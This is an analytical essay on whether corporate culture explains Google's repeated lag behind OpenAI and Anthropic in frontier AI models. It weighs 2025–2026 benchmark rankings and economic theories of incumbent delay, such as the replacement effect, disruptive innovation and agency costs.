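# Does organisational culture explain which companies lead in frontier AI? The evidence from Google and the AI labs

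## What is the claim about culture, and who has led in frontier models so far?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose measured ability is at or near the best at a given date. Companies build these models in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns from a very large body of data to predict text, and often images and sound. In post-training, engineers refine it for particular skills such as coding. Both stages use compute, the chip time needed to train, test and run models. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it uses, rents out and sells.

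Two kinds of company compete to build these models. An incumbent is a large firm with a profitable business that predates the new technology, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. An independent AI lab is a company that was founded to build AI models and is not owned by an incumbent. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google had two AI groups for most of the 2010s: Google Brain, which started inside the company, and DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. In 2023 it merged them into Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

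Google's advantages should have made it hard to catch. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and the company has its own chips. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026), a commentary by a writer with twenty years in the search business, also cites $63.3 billion of search and related revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and over a billion monthly users of the Gemini app.

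Even so, Google has fallen behind twice. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google took three more years to reach first place on the Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reported that this was Google's first time in the lead. Google led again in February 2026, but by mid-August its best model shared eleventh place, according to 설 (2026), in *이대로는 안 된다"⋯AI 경쟁 격화에 다급해진 구글, 딥마인드 '본사 통제' 강화*, a Korean report that draws on Reuters. Google regained first place in late October for about twelve days.

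### The strong claim and the weak claim

One common explanation is that large firms judge their staff by the wrong measures, divide compute by internal bargaining and act slowly, while a young company with one purpose does none of this. People often call this explanation "culture". Strictly, organisational culture means the shared habits, beliefs and unwritten rules that shape what people in a firm do. Formal structure (who reports to whom) and pay rules are separate, though someone who blames "culture" may well have them in mind. The distinction affects what we should expect to see, because a chief executive can redraw the departments in a week, whereas habits usually take years to change.

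The strong form of the claim is that, among companies with enough chips, money and researchers to compete, the one with the best culture will lead. If so, the order of the labs should change slowly, because culture changes slowly. Other incumbents should have the same trouble as Google, and spending more should make little difference to the companies that are behind until their culture changes too.

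The weak form of the claim is that culture slows down firms that otherwise have the means to lead. If so, Google could lead some of the time, but it could not do as well as its resources would suggest, year after year, with the old habits in place. This version is easier to believe and harder to test, since nobody can observe a second Google with the same chips and different habits. Researchers can instead compare Google before and after a change in how it works, Google with other incumbents, and independent labs when small with the same labs once they have thousands of staff. Each comparison is imperfect, because money, talent and strategy tend to change at the same time.

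A defender of the strong claim might retreat to a position between the two. Culture could shift the odds without settling any particular result, much as the better football team wins the league but still loses some matches. On this view, a single lead or slump proves little, and labs should be compared by the share of time each spends in front.

### Delay, friction and lack of conviction

A firm can look slow from outside for quite different reasons, and only some of them have anything to do with culture.

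Rational delay occurs when an incumbent, even a well-run one, holds back because a new product would cut its existing profits. Dias argues that Google is in this position. It earns its money from advertisements beside search results, and an assistant that writes the code or books the trip never shows a results page, so "every incentive inside Google points the other way." Dias applies the same reasoning to chips, since renting a TPU to Anthropic brings in revenue this quarter, while the return from using it to train Gemini is uncertain. If rational delay is the cause, we would expect Google to lag where a product threatens search and keep pace elsewhere. We would also expect it to have working technology that it chooses not to release, and to speed up once a rival has begun to take the profits it was protecting.

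Organisational friction is delay or misdirected effort that a firm's leaders don't want, caused by layers of approval, rivalry between units or badly chosen performance measures. A firm with this problem misses its own targets, including ones that don't threaten its existing profits. It improves when somebody removes an approval step or settles a quarrel, without new money or chips.

Conviction is the belief among a firm's leaders that larger training runs will keep producing better models, shown by committing money and chips before there is proof. A firm without it can be quick, well organised and have no existing profits to protect, and still lose because it trains smaller models than its rivals. Its largest training runs should be smaller and later than theirs, and the gap should start to close once a rival's success provides the proof.

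These expectations already help narrow down the explanations for Google's slump of 2026. Lack of conviction fits poorly. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reported in July that Google was on track to spend $190 billion that year, largely on AI, and Dias quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on "our most ambitious pre-training run yet." The same explanation is much more plausible for 2020, when OpenAI made its bet on scale with GPT-3. Deliberate delay also fits the 2026 slump poorly, at least for the flagship model, because a company that means to hold a product back has no reason to announce a release date. At its developers' conference in May, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it missed that date and still had not released the model in late September.

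That seems to leave friction as the explanation, but an experiment could also simply have failed, a possibility that arguments about culture tend to skip. Dias cites a July Bloomberg report that the model's coding fell short of Google's own goals, and that an attempt to fix this by changing the training data had disappointed. Well-run labs have had failed training runs too, so a missed deadline alone isn't enough to tell a bad organisation from bad luck.

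Google's weakness at coding fits several explanations. A DeepMind employee who worked on training told Axios that Google had not prioritised agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job step by step with tools, while it raced to defend search from ChatGPT. Dias would call this rational delay, because Google neglected the kind of assistant that would let people do without search. It could equally be friction, if coding lost out in disputes over chips, or low conviction, if leaders doubted the value of coding agents until Anthropic's sales convinced them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what Google's leaders wanted and when, which outsiders learn mostly from leaks and anonymous staff. Google disputes that low morale has held back its models.

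Of these explanations, conviction is closest to culture in the strict sense because it is a shared belief. Friction is partly cultural and partly structural, and rational delay is not cultural. If rational delay explained most of Google's record, the claim about culture would be wrong even though Google was slow, and adopting OpenAI's habits would change little as long as Google kept its search business.

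### What counts as leading

Any test of these claims needs to know who was ahead, and that depends on the measure.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. The benchmarks fall into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of them, AA-Briefcase, sets models office projects that would run over several weeks, and carries 15% of the weight. It produces an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, which Artificial Analysis converts into a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon a rating of 1,700, which becomes 0.60 and contributes 9 points to the index. The earlier Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,609, gets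 about 8.3. Neon leads Carbon by one point on the index, and this single benchmark would account for most of that lead. Gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of which company is better at building models.

A model's score also depends on how long it may work on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which costs ten times as much, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Rankings normally use the highest setting. The leading model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, against $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon, so ranking models by ability per dollar would produce a rather different order.

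A bigger difficulty is that the test keeps changing. Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of the index in 2026, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* noted that the move to version 4.0 in January lowered the top score from 73 to 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on 1 September. Eight days and two versions later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave the same model a score of 53. Some updates barely change the ranking, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported of version 4.1.1 in August, but others change it more. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the version in use at the end of September, but on version 5, a month later, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

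The changes were made for good reasons. Models had come close to the maximum on one of the older tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) wanted more private questions so that labs could not tune their models to the exam. But the newer versions give more weight to agentic work, at which Gemini had long been weak, so Google's slump may partly reflect the change in tests. In February, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) ranked that model first overall and first on a test of command-line work, with 54%. On the harder successor to that test, the same model scored about 4%, calculated from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which reports that the newer model gained 53 points to reach 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's overall score fell from 57 in February (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*) to 30 in September.

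So part of Google's fall came from a weakness that the February index hardly counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro already trailed four other models that month on the index's test of real-world office tasks. The rest of the fall happened because rivals released much stronger models between June and September, while Google released no large one. Its eleventh-placed model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, came from its line of smaller, cheaper models. The index also leaves out some of Google's strengths because it mostly tests English text. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning separately, and Google held the top three places on that measure in February.

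The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to comparisons over years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *a* for each benchmark, by finding the values that make an S-shaped curve in *a*(*C* − *D*) best fit the models' actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the research behind the method and that some Google DeepMind researchers took part. The method leaves little room to favour Google, since the difficulties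 are estimated from the scores rather than set by hand. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a similar index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart.

The website LMArena ranks models by users' votes instead. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro entered that ranking in first place in March 2025, eight months before Google first led the Intelligence Index. The rankings reflect which answers people like to read, and most visitors will not check whether a long piece of code works.

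Usage and revenue can move in the opposite direction from ability. Dias cites figures from Comscore, an audience-measurement company, for the share of prompts that a panel of Americans sent to each AI assistant. Gemini's share rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Google was losing its place on the index during much the same months. It did worse among developers. According to Axios, no Gemini model was among the ten most used in July on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Consumers mostly use the assistant that is already on their phone or in their browser, so distribution probably explains much of the Comscore figures.

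Revenue is even harder to use as a measure of who leads. Most of Google's comes from search advertising, which doesn't show how good its models are. Its cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, but some of that comes from competitors. Anthropic has committed $200 billion over five years to Google's cloud and chips, according to a report in The Information that Dias cites. Google's revenue can therefore rise because Claude is doing well.

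Finally, all these measures cover only the models that companies let outsiders use, and release dates can depend on things other than a model's ability. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. The best model on a given day may well be missing from every ranking. This makes rational delay especially hard to test, because the strongest evidence for it would be a good model that Google had built but not released.

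### Who was ahead, and when

The dates below are based on several measures, because no single measure covers the whole period. Versions in the right-hand column refer to the Intelligence Index, and scores are comparable only within the same version. The GPT-4 figure comes from Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Standing | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3, about sixteen times the size of T5, Google's largest released text model | Model size |
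| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; Google has no chatbot open to the general public | Public use |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 first at 122 | Epoch Capabilities Index (Globaia) |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first | User votes on LMArena |
| 18 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, 3 points above GPT-5.1 | Version 3.0 (Artificial Analysis) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 first at 50; Claude Opus 4.5 at 49; Gemini 3 Pro at 48 | Version 4.0 (The Decoder) |
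| 19 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 57; Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 | Version 4.0 (The Decoder) |
| 6–13 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 first at 63; Google's best model joint eleventh | Version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis; 설) |
| 4 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 first; Google seventh among labs | Version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis) |
| 9 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tie for first at 53 | Version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis) |
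| 30 September 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53, level with GPT-6 Astra; selected users only | Version 4.3 series (Artificial Analysis) |
| 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58; GPT-6 Astra at 57; Gemini 4 Argon at 50 | Version 5.0 (Artificial Analysis) |
| 28 October 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 59; selected users only | Version 5.0 (Artificial Analysis) |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 first at 65 | Version 5.0 series (Artificial Analysis) |
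| 18 November 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon third at 61, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Version 5.0 series (Artificial Analysis) |

FORSMILE's list of the main AI news for the week to 6 December includes no newer flagship model from any of the three companies. Google's news that week was Gemini 4 Live, a voice product.

Two of Google's entries in the table need qualification. Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra but did not put Google in the lead; Artificial Analysis described a return to the top three labs. Carbon did come first, but Google had opened it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and it still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 remained ahead that day among models that anyone could use. Counting only those models, Google last led the index in February. Neon, which came third, was open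 to the public from the start.

All of Google's leads were short. OpenAI and Anthropic passed Gemini 3 Pro "within weeks", according to VentureBeat's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Gemini 3.1 Pro led for "a few weeks", according to Dias, and Carbon led for about twelve days. If the first two of these leads each lasted about a month, Google has ranked first on the index for roughly ten of the fifty-five weeks since it first reached the top. Even if the true figure is twice that, Google has been behind for most of that period.

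Short leads are normal for every lab, though. On Epoch AI's scale the best score has climbed from 122 to 174 since March 2023, and Globaia counts twelve times that the record passed from one lab to another, an average of about three and a half months per lead. The field has also become more crowded. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) observes that only one or two labs at a time held the frontier for most of the period since late 2022, but that six labs had a model scoring above 50 by July 2026. Google was not among the six but Meta was, which counts against the view that incumbents as a class can't keep up.

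Anthropic held first place from 9 June 2026 until OpenAI drew level on 9 September, with three models in succession: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Google, by contrast, has led with one model each time and has had no successor ready when a rival responded. The ability to produce the next model in time seems to reflect the organisation more than any one score does, so Anthropic's run is better evidence for the culture claim than the rankings themselves. However, the run covers only one summer, and devoting a larger share of compute to training could produce the same pattern.

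The strong claim is hard to reconcile with how quickly Google's position changed. Google went from first to eleventh between February and August 2026 and was first again by the end of October. Eight months is very little time for the habits of thousands of people to decay and recover, but it is long enough for a failed training run and a successful one, or for a few decisions about chips to take effect. Culture could better explain the older gap. Five and a half years passed between GPT-3 and Google's first lead on the index, and for most of that time Google had the chips, money and researchers that might have closed the gap.

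## Why might a large, successful firm be slow to take up a new technology?

Long before language models existed, economists and management researchers studied why large firms miss new technologies, looking at disk drives, copiers and the machines that print computer chips. In some of their explanations, a well-run company would choose to delay, while in others the delay results from how people inside the firm communicate, how the firm pays them and who controls the resources they share. Either kind of explanation could account for how long Google took to reach first place.

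### The replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would gain from the same invention. A monopolist that earns a profit *P* today and would earn *P′* with the invention gains only *P′* − *P*. A newcomer gains the whole of *P′* because it has no existing profit to lose. Jean Tirole later called this the replacement effect, because the monopolist is largely replacing its own profits.

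A successful firm may have little to gain from a new technology that would replace its existing product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search firm earns 100 a year, and that a chatbot would make search obsolete and earn its owner 120 a year. Building the chatbot costs the equivalent of 30 a year. A start-up would gain 120, so it should build the chatbot. The search firm would gain only 20, which is less than the cost, so it should not. Its managers could reach that decision even if they were quick, bold and free of internal rivalry.

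Arrow's own case was an invention that cuts the cost of making an existing product from *c* to *c′* per unit. He compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses the method to many competing firms. If the saving is so large that even a monopolist using the new method would charge less than *c*, the old method does not limit the price and the inventor collects the full *P′*. If the saving is smaller, the firms will pay at most *c* − *c′* per unit, because they can go back to the old method, and the inventor collects that amount on every unit the industry makes. The monopolist still gains less, because it keeps its price up by producing less and so saves money on fewer units.

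The start-up's gain can never exceed the search firm's by more than *P*, the old profit, so the replacement effect matters less as the new product's profit grows. If the chatbot would earn 1,000 a year instead of 120, the search firm would gain 900 and the start-up 1,000, and both should build it. Delay can therefore be rational if a firm expects AI to be a somewhat better search engine, but much less so if it expects AI to become a far bigger business than search. Leaders have to guess how much the new product will earn, so conviction matters even in the purely economic account.

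People also apply Arrow's result more widely than he did. In his monopoly case, only the monopolist can invent. He regarded a dominant firm as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic" if newcomers could attack it with their own inventions. Google's leaders may have thought in 2020 that nobody could seriously threaten search, but they could hardly think so after ChatGPT.

The result also holds less reliably for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, points out that a firm with both an old and a new product can sell each to the customers who will pay most for it. A search firm might keep showing advertisements beside quick look-ups and charge a subscription for long conversations. A newcomer with only the new product can't do this. In one version of the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*,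 a monopolist has more to gain than a newcomer if and only if the new product is better than the old one.

### The case for moving first

In the example, the search firm behaves as though it could choose a world without chatbots. Usually it can't, because if it doesn't build one somebody else will. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery turned this objection into a model in 1982, which Gilbert restates in the survey. An incumbent and a newcomer bid for the patent on a new technology, and the higher bidder is certain to get it. Write π_M for the incumbent's profit if it wins and remains a monopolist. If the newcomer wins, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns π_I while the newcomer earns π_E. The incumbent will bid up to π_M − π_I and the newcomer up to π_E, so the incumbent wins if

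π_M − π_I > π_E, which is the same as π_M > π_I + π_E.

When the old product still has some value, the incumbent normally has more to lose from a newcomer's arrival than the newcomer has to gain, because two firms competing on price earn less together than a single firm would.

Now suppose people would keep using search alongside the chatbot. The search firm earns 120 a year if it owns both. If a start-up launches the chatbot instead, the search firm earns 50 and the start-up earns 40. The search firm should therefore pay up to 70 a year to launch the chatbot first, while the start-up should pay only up to 40.

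So launching is worth 20 to the search firm if no rival is coming, and 70 if one certainly is. If the chance of a rival is *q*, and launching first would keep that rival out, the value is 20 + 50*q*. With a cost of 30, the firm should build the chatbot once it thinks the chance is above one in five. A well-run incumbent with these numbers would wait only if it thought competition unlikely. It could be wrong about that, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the bad forecast from complacency.

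The assumption that the incumbent can keep its rival out fits language models poorly. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a patent gives perfect protection and is the only way into the market. Google had published the transformer, and several companies were building on it, so an early Google chatbot would hardly have stopped OpenAI from releasing one as well. The search firm would then be choosing whether to face competitors with a chatbot of its own or without one. It would still have a reason to build one, but a weaker reason than the chance to keep a monopoly.

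Other economists questioned different assumptions. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that the result depends on the winner being unable to sell the patent afterwards. If the winner can sell, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) assumed that spending more on research raises a firm's chances of success without guaranteeing it, and showed that the incumbent then invests less than the challenger.

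The reason is again Arrow's replacement effect. In the version Gilbert describes, a firm's chance of having made the discovery by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*), where *h* rises with its spending. Until one of them succeeds, the search firm keeps collecting its 100 a year and the start-up collects nothing, so the start-up has more reason to hurry. Reinganum's result holds when the invention makes the old product worthless. When the old product remains a close substitute, the incumbent can again have the stronger incentive to invest, and Gilbert mentions numerical examples in which it invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

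A firm that leads in research can also have good reasons to slow down. Gilbert describes simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of success depends on both its past and current research spending. The firm that is ahead can ease off and rely on what it already knows, while the firm behind spends more to catch up. If Google did ease off and rely on its earlier research between 2017 and 2022, it might still have been behaving sensibly.

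These models are hard to refute as a group, because together they allow an incumbent to be either fast or slow, but individual versions are easier to test. If only the replacement effect applied, an incumbent would be late only where its own products were at risk. If pre-emption were stronger, incumbents would usually be early whenever they could see a rival coming. Neither account would easily explain an incumbent that had a working product, expected a rival to launch one and stood to lose a great deal, but still waited. In that case we should look for the cause inside the firm.

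### Listening to existing customers

The best-known explanation of this kind is the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. His main evidence in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) is the history of hard disk makers. Around 1980, the established firms sold 14-inch drives to makers of mainframe computers, who wanted 300 to 400 megabytes of storage. New companies brought out 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes, which was too little for a mainframe but enough for the smaller minicomputer. Two-thirds of the established firms never made an 8-inch drive, and the rest were about two years late. The small drives improved until they were good enough for mainframes, and eventually every maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

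Christensen did not think the established disk-drive makers were badly run. They asked their best customers what they wanted and put money into the projects those customers would pay for. The new drive was worse by the customers' standards and was expected to bring lower profits, so each time the firms assigned engineers and money to other projects. The same firms were good at improvements their customers did want, even technically difficult ones. Christensen's remedy was to put the new product in a separate unit, small enough for small orders to matter.

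Christensen's general theory is that incumbents improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, until the products are better than most customers need, which he calls overshoot. This leaves room for a simpler, cheaper product. The incumbents could respond but don't, and by the time the new product has improved, they are in serious trouble.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015) checked this account against Christensen's own examples. They took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel and questioned 79 experts, about one per case, without mentioning disruption until the end. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory.

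| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products overshot what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The seven cases with all four features included Amazon and the software company Salesforce. Seven is a low number, given that the theory's own proponents chose the examples. If the four features had occurred independently of one another, four or five of the 77 cases would have had all of them by chance. There is therefore little evidence that the features occur together as the theory requires.

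Christensen also made some bad predictions. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk makers were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive just as they had ignored earlier small drives. A marketing executive at one of these firms disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. The executive was right, because the larger formats survived and the 1.8-inch drive died out.

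Some of the King and Baatartogtokh cases had more ordinary explanations. In at least 40% of the cases, a change in conditions had made large scale more profitable, so only a few firms could survive, whether old or new. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. If five incumbents and 45 equally capable start-ups look for the best way to use a new technology, a start-up will find it nine times out of ten. People then compare the winner's culture with the incumbents' and forget the 44 start-ups that failed. Anyone comparing OpenAI with Google could easily make the same mistake, though the risk is smaller for the most expensive models, which few start-ups could ever afford to train.

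Christensen answered earlier statistical tests by arguing that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories supported his theory. That defence works less well against King and Baatartogtokh's study, which is built on case histories. In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, read the study's counts more cautiously than King and Baatartogtokh did. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock disputed the study's conclusions, while Zuckerman asked whether both sides had been arguing about the wrong parts of the theory.

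A better defence of the theory is that overshoot matters when a newcomer takes an incumbent's least demanding customers. In the sequel, Christensen and Michael Raynor also allowed for new products that first attract people who were not buying anything before, which does not require overshoot. The other three elements each apply to between 60% and 70% of the cases. That record supports using the theory as a warning about what can go wrong, as King and Baatartogtokh recommend, but it is a poor basis for forecasting that Google would lose to OpenAI or for claiming that it lost by listening to its customers.

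### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied firms that tried to follow a new technology and still failed. *Architectural Innovation* (1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's parts from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts fit together. An architectural innovation keeps most of the parts but changes how they work together.

Such a change is harder for an established firm than it looks. Once a product has a standard design, the firm organises itself around it. The team for each part learns which other teams to talk to, which problems deserve attention and which to ignore. After some years, people stop thinking about these habits because they work. When the way the parts fit together changes, the habits lead engineers to ask the wrong questions, and nobody notices because each part still looks familiar.

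Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. The industry's leader changed with almost every new generation of machine, even though established firms usually spent heavily on the next one. Engineers at Kasper Instruments, an early leader, examined a rival machine from Canon and concluded that it was a copy of their own. They had missed a change in how Canon's machine set the small gap between the pattern and the silicon, and this change affected much of the rest of the design. Replacement can't easily explain a failure like this, because Kasper was trying to compete.

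Two of their better-known examples are Xerox and RCA. Xerox had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, but it took almost eight years to answer the small copiers that competitors introduced in the 1970s, and meanwhile lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but RCA saw little point in selling it. Sony used technology licensed from RCA to enter the American market with such a radio, and RCA then struggled to match it.

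Google's experience with the transformer is clearly similar. Google had the network design, the chips and the data, and OpenAI mainly added a way of putting such things together. This theory comes closest of those here to culture in the strict sense, because the problem is unwritten habits that the firm can't easily see. Such habits change slowly, so the theory is a plausible explanation for the years before 2025 but a poor one for the quick fall and recovery of 2026. It would not apply if Google's weaknesses turned out to be in the parts, such as too few chips or poor training data.

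### Why large firms control risky work badly

In *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1989), the economist Bengt Holmström argues that bureaucracy, usually seen as a fault of large firms, can be the best available answer to a real problem. He starts from the fact that some work is easy to measure and some is not. A manager can see within days whether a change to an advertising system raised revenue. But a research project may show nothing for three years and then fail, and the manager can't tell whether the researcher was unlucky or idle.

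A firm that does both routine work and research has no good way to reward both. If it pays well for measurable results, people neglect research. If it pays for research results, researchers carry a lot of risk that they can't control. If it weakens all the rewards, it has to keep routine work on track with rules, approvals and limits on what people may do without asking, which get in the way of research. A small firm that does only research doesn't need these controls. Holmström also argues that coordinating routine work leads capital markets to impose financial constraints, which hurt risky projects too.

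Arrow had taken a more favourable view of large firms. He argued that nobody will insure a research project, because insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many projects, each small relative to its total revenue. Arrow and Holmström may well both be right, since Arrow was writing about a firm's ability to bear risk and Holmström about whether its employees have reason to take any. Google could afford dozens of failed research projects, but joining one might still have been unwise for an individual engineer there.

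Some evidence supports Holmström. *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, an empirical study of engineers' employment contracts, argues that small firms are better at tying rewards to performance in research, and so attract and keep more capable engineers. A small lab's contracts may therefore explain part of what looks like a better culture.

Holmström's theory applies to any firm that combines routine work with risky projects, whatever its age or founding ideals. OpenAI and Anthropic now have sales teams, customer support and services that must not go down, so they should be acquiring the same controls. It would be evidence against the theory if they kept growing without becoming more cautious or bureaucratic, or if a large firm with a big routine business kept backing risky projects as readily as its smaller rivals.

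### When the old and new businesses share assets

Christensen's separate unit seems to avoid most of these problems, because a firm can in principle copy a start-up internally. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) follows two of the largest computer companies after they did this. IBM, which dominated mainframes, set up an independent group that brought out the IBM PC in 1981. Microsoft, which dominated operating systems for personal computers, built a separate internet business around its web browser in the 1990s. Both companies moved quickly and were very successful at first.

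The new units were never completely separate from the old businesses. IBM's PC group relied on the company's name and its standing with corporate customers, and Microsoft's browser group relied on Windows to reach users. As the new businesses grew, they needed to use these shared assets in ways that harmed the old businesses. Selling mainframes to banks depends on a reputation for reliability, but a PC maker has to ship new models fast and cheaply. Microsoft's internet group wanted software that would run on any computer, while the Windows group wanted to give people a reason to buy Windows.

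According to Bresnahan and colleagues, the conflict harmed both the old business and the new one. In both companies, they say, senior management eventually settled it by giving the old business control of the new one, which "effectively crippled the new business". Economists call the underlying problem a diseconomy of scope, meaning that two businesses do worse together than apart.

On this explanation, a firm can be slow even if its managers act quickly and see the change coming. Each side was right about what its own business needed, so a friendlier culture would not have removed the disagreement. Google's obvious shared assets are its brand, its access to billions of users and its chips, which search, cloud customers and the Gemini researchers all want. If the theory is right, Google should start strongly and then face disputes that grow as the new business grows. But sharing can also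 help, as Google's phones and browser have probably helped Gemini. If such benefits outweighed the conflicts, Google's size would be a net advantage and the theory would not explain its slumps.

Other critics doubt that a separate unit is always worth trying. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later article that builds on the 77-case study, objects that Christensen's advice ignores whether a firm has the skills for the new market and whether that market is worth winning. An established firm may do better to leave the industry. Fujifilm survived the end of photographic film mainly by applying its knowledge of chemicals to coatings and cosmetics, while its digital cameras contributed little.

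### How much of the delay is rational?

All these mechanisms can operate at once. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, the economist Mitsuru Igami (2017) estimated how much each one contributed in the hard disk industry, which had inspired Christensen. Igami used a record of the world's hard disk makers from 1981 to 1998 and concentrated on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Firms that already made the older drive were slower to adopt the new one than newcomers were.

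Igami modelled an industry with a few large sellers who plan ahead. Each year, a maker of the old drive decides whether to leave the industry, carry on as before or pay to add the new drive, and a potential newcomer decides whether to pay to enter. Every firm considers what the others are likely to do. Three forces affect the incumbents' decisions. New drives will take sales from their old ones (economists call this cannibalisation), which gives them a reason to wait, but moving early may discourage newcomers. Adopting the new drive may also cost incumbents more or less than it costs newcomers.

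Igami estimated demand and costs from the data, found the innovation costs that best explained the firms' decisions, and used the resulting model to work out what would have happened without each force. Fear of cutting into existing sales explains at least 57% of the innovation gap between incumbents and newcomers. The incumbents were slower even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt their rivals and a substantial cost advantage. Igami's 2013 draft put the figure at 51%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the model's design.

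The cost advantage may be the more interesting finding for the argument about culture. Nobody can observe the full cost of adopting a new technology, so a model like this estimates it from firms' behaviour. Severe bureaucracy or stale habits should have made the estimate unusually high for incumbents, but it was lower for them than for other firms. Their experience and resources seem to have more than offset any such friction.

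The model assumes that managers weigh future profits correctly, so it may count a mistaken reluctance to upset existing customers as a rational wish to protect existing sales. Christensen and Arrow would expect much the same behaviour from a disk maker, and data on when firms launched a product can't fully separate managers who calculated that waiting would be more profitable from those who never seriously considered launching sooner. The figure also comes from one product change in one industry, so it can't be assumed to apply to search and chatbots.

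Still, Igami's result shows that an incumbent can adopt a technology later than its rivals mostly because it has more to lose, even in an industry famous for complacent incumbents. Slowness alone therefore doesn't prove that a firm has a bad culture. To blame culture for a delay, we need some evidence that moving faster would have been profitable for the firm and that its leaders knew it.

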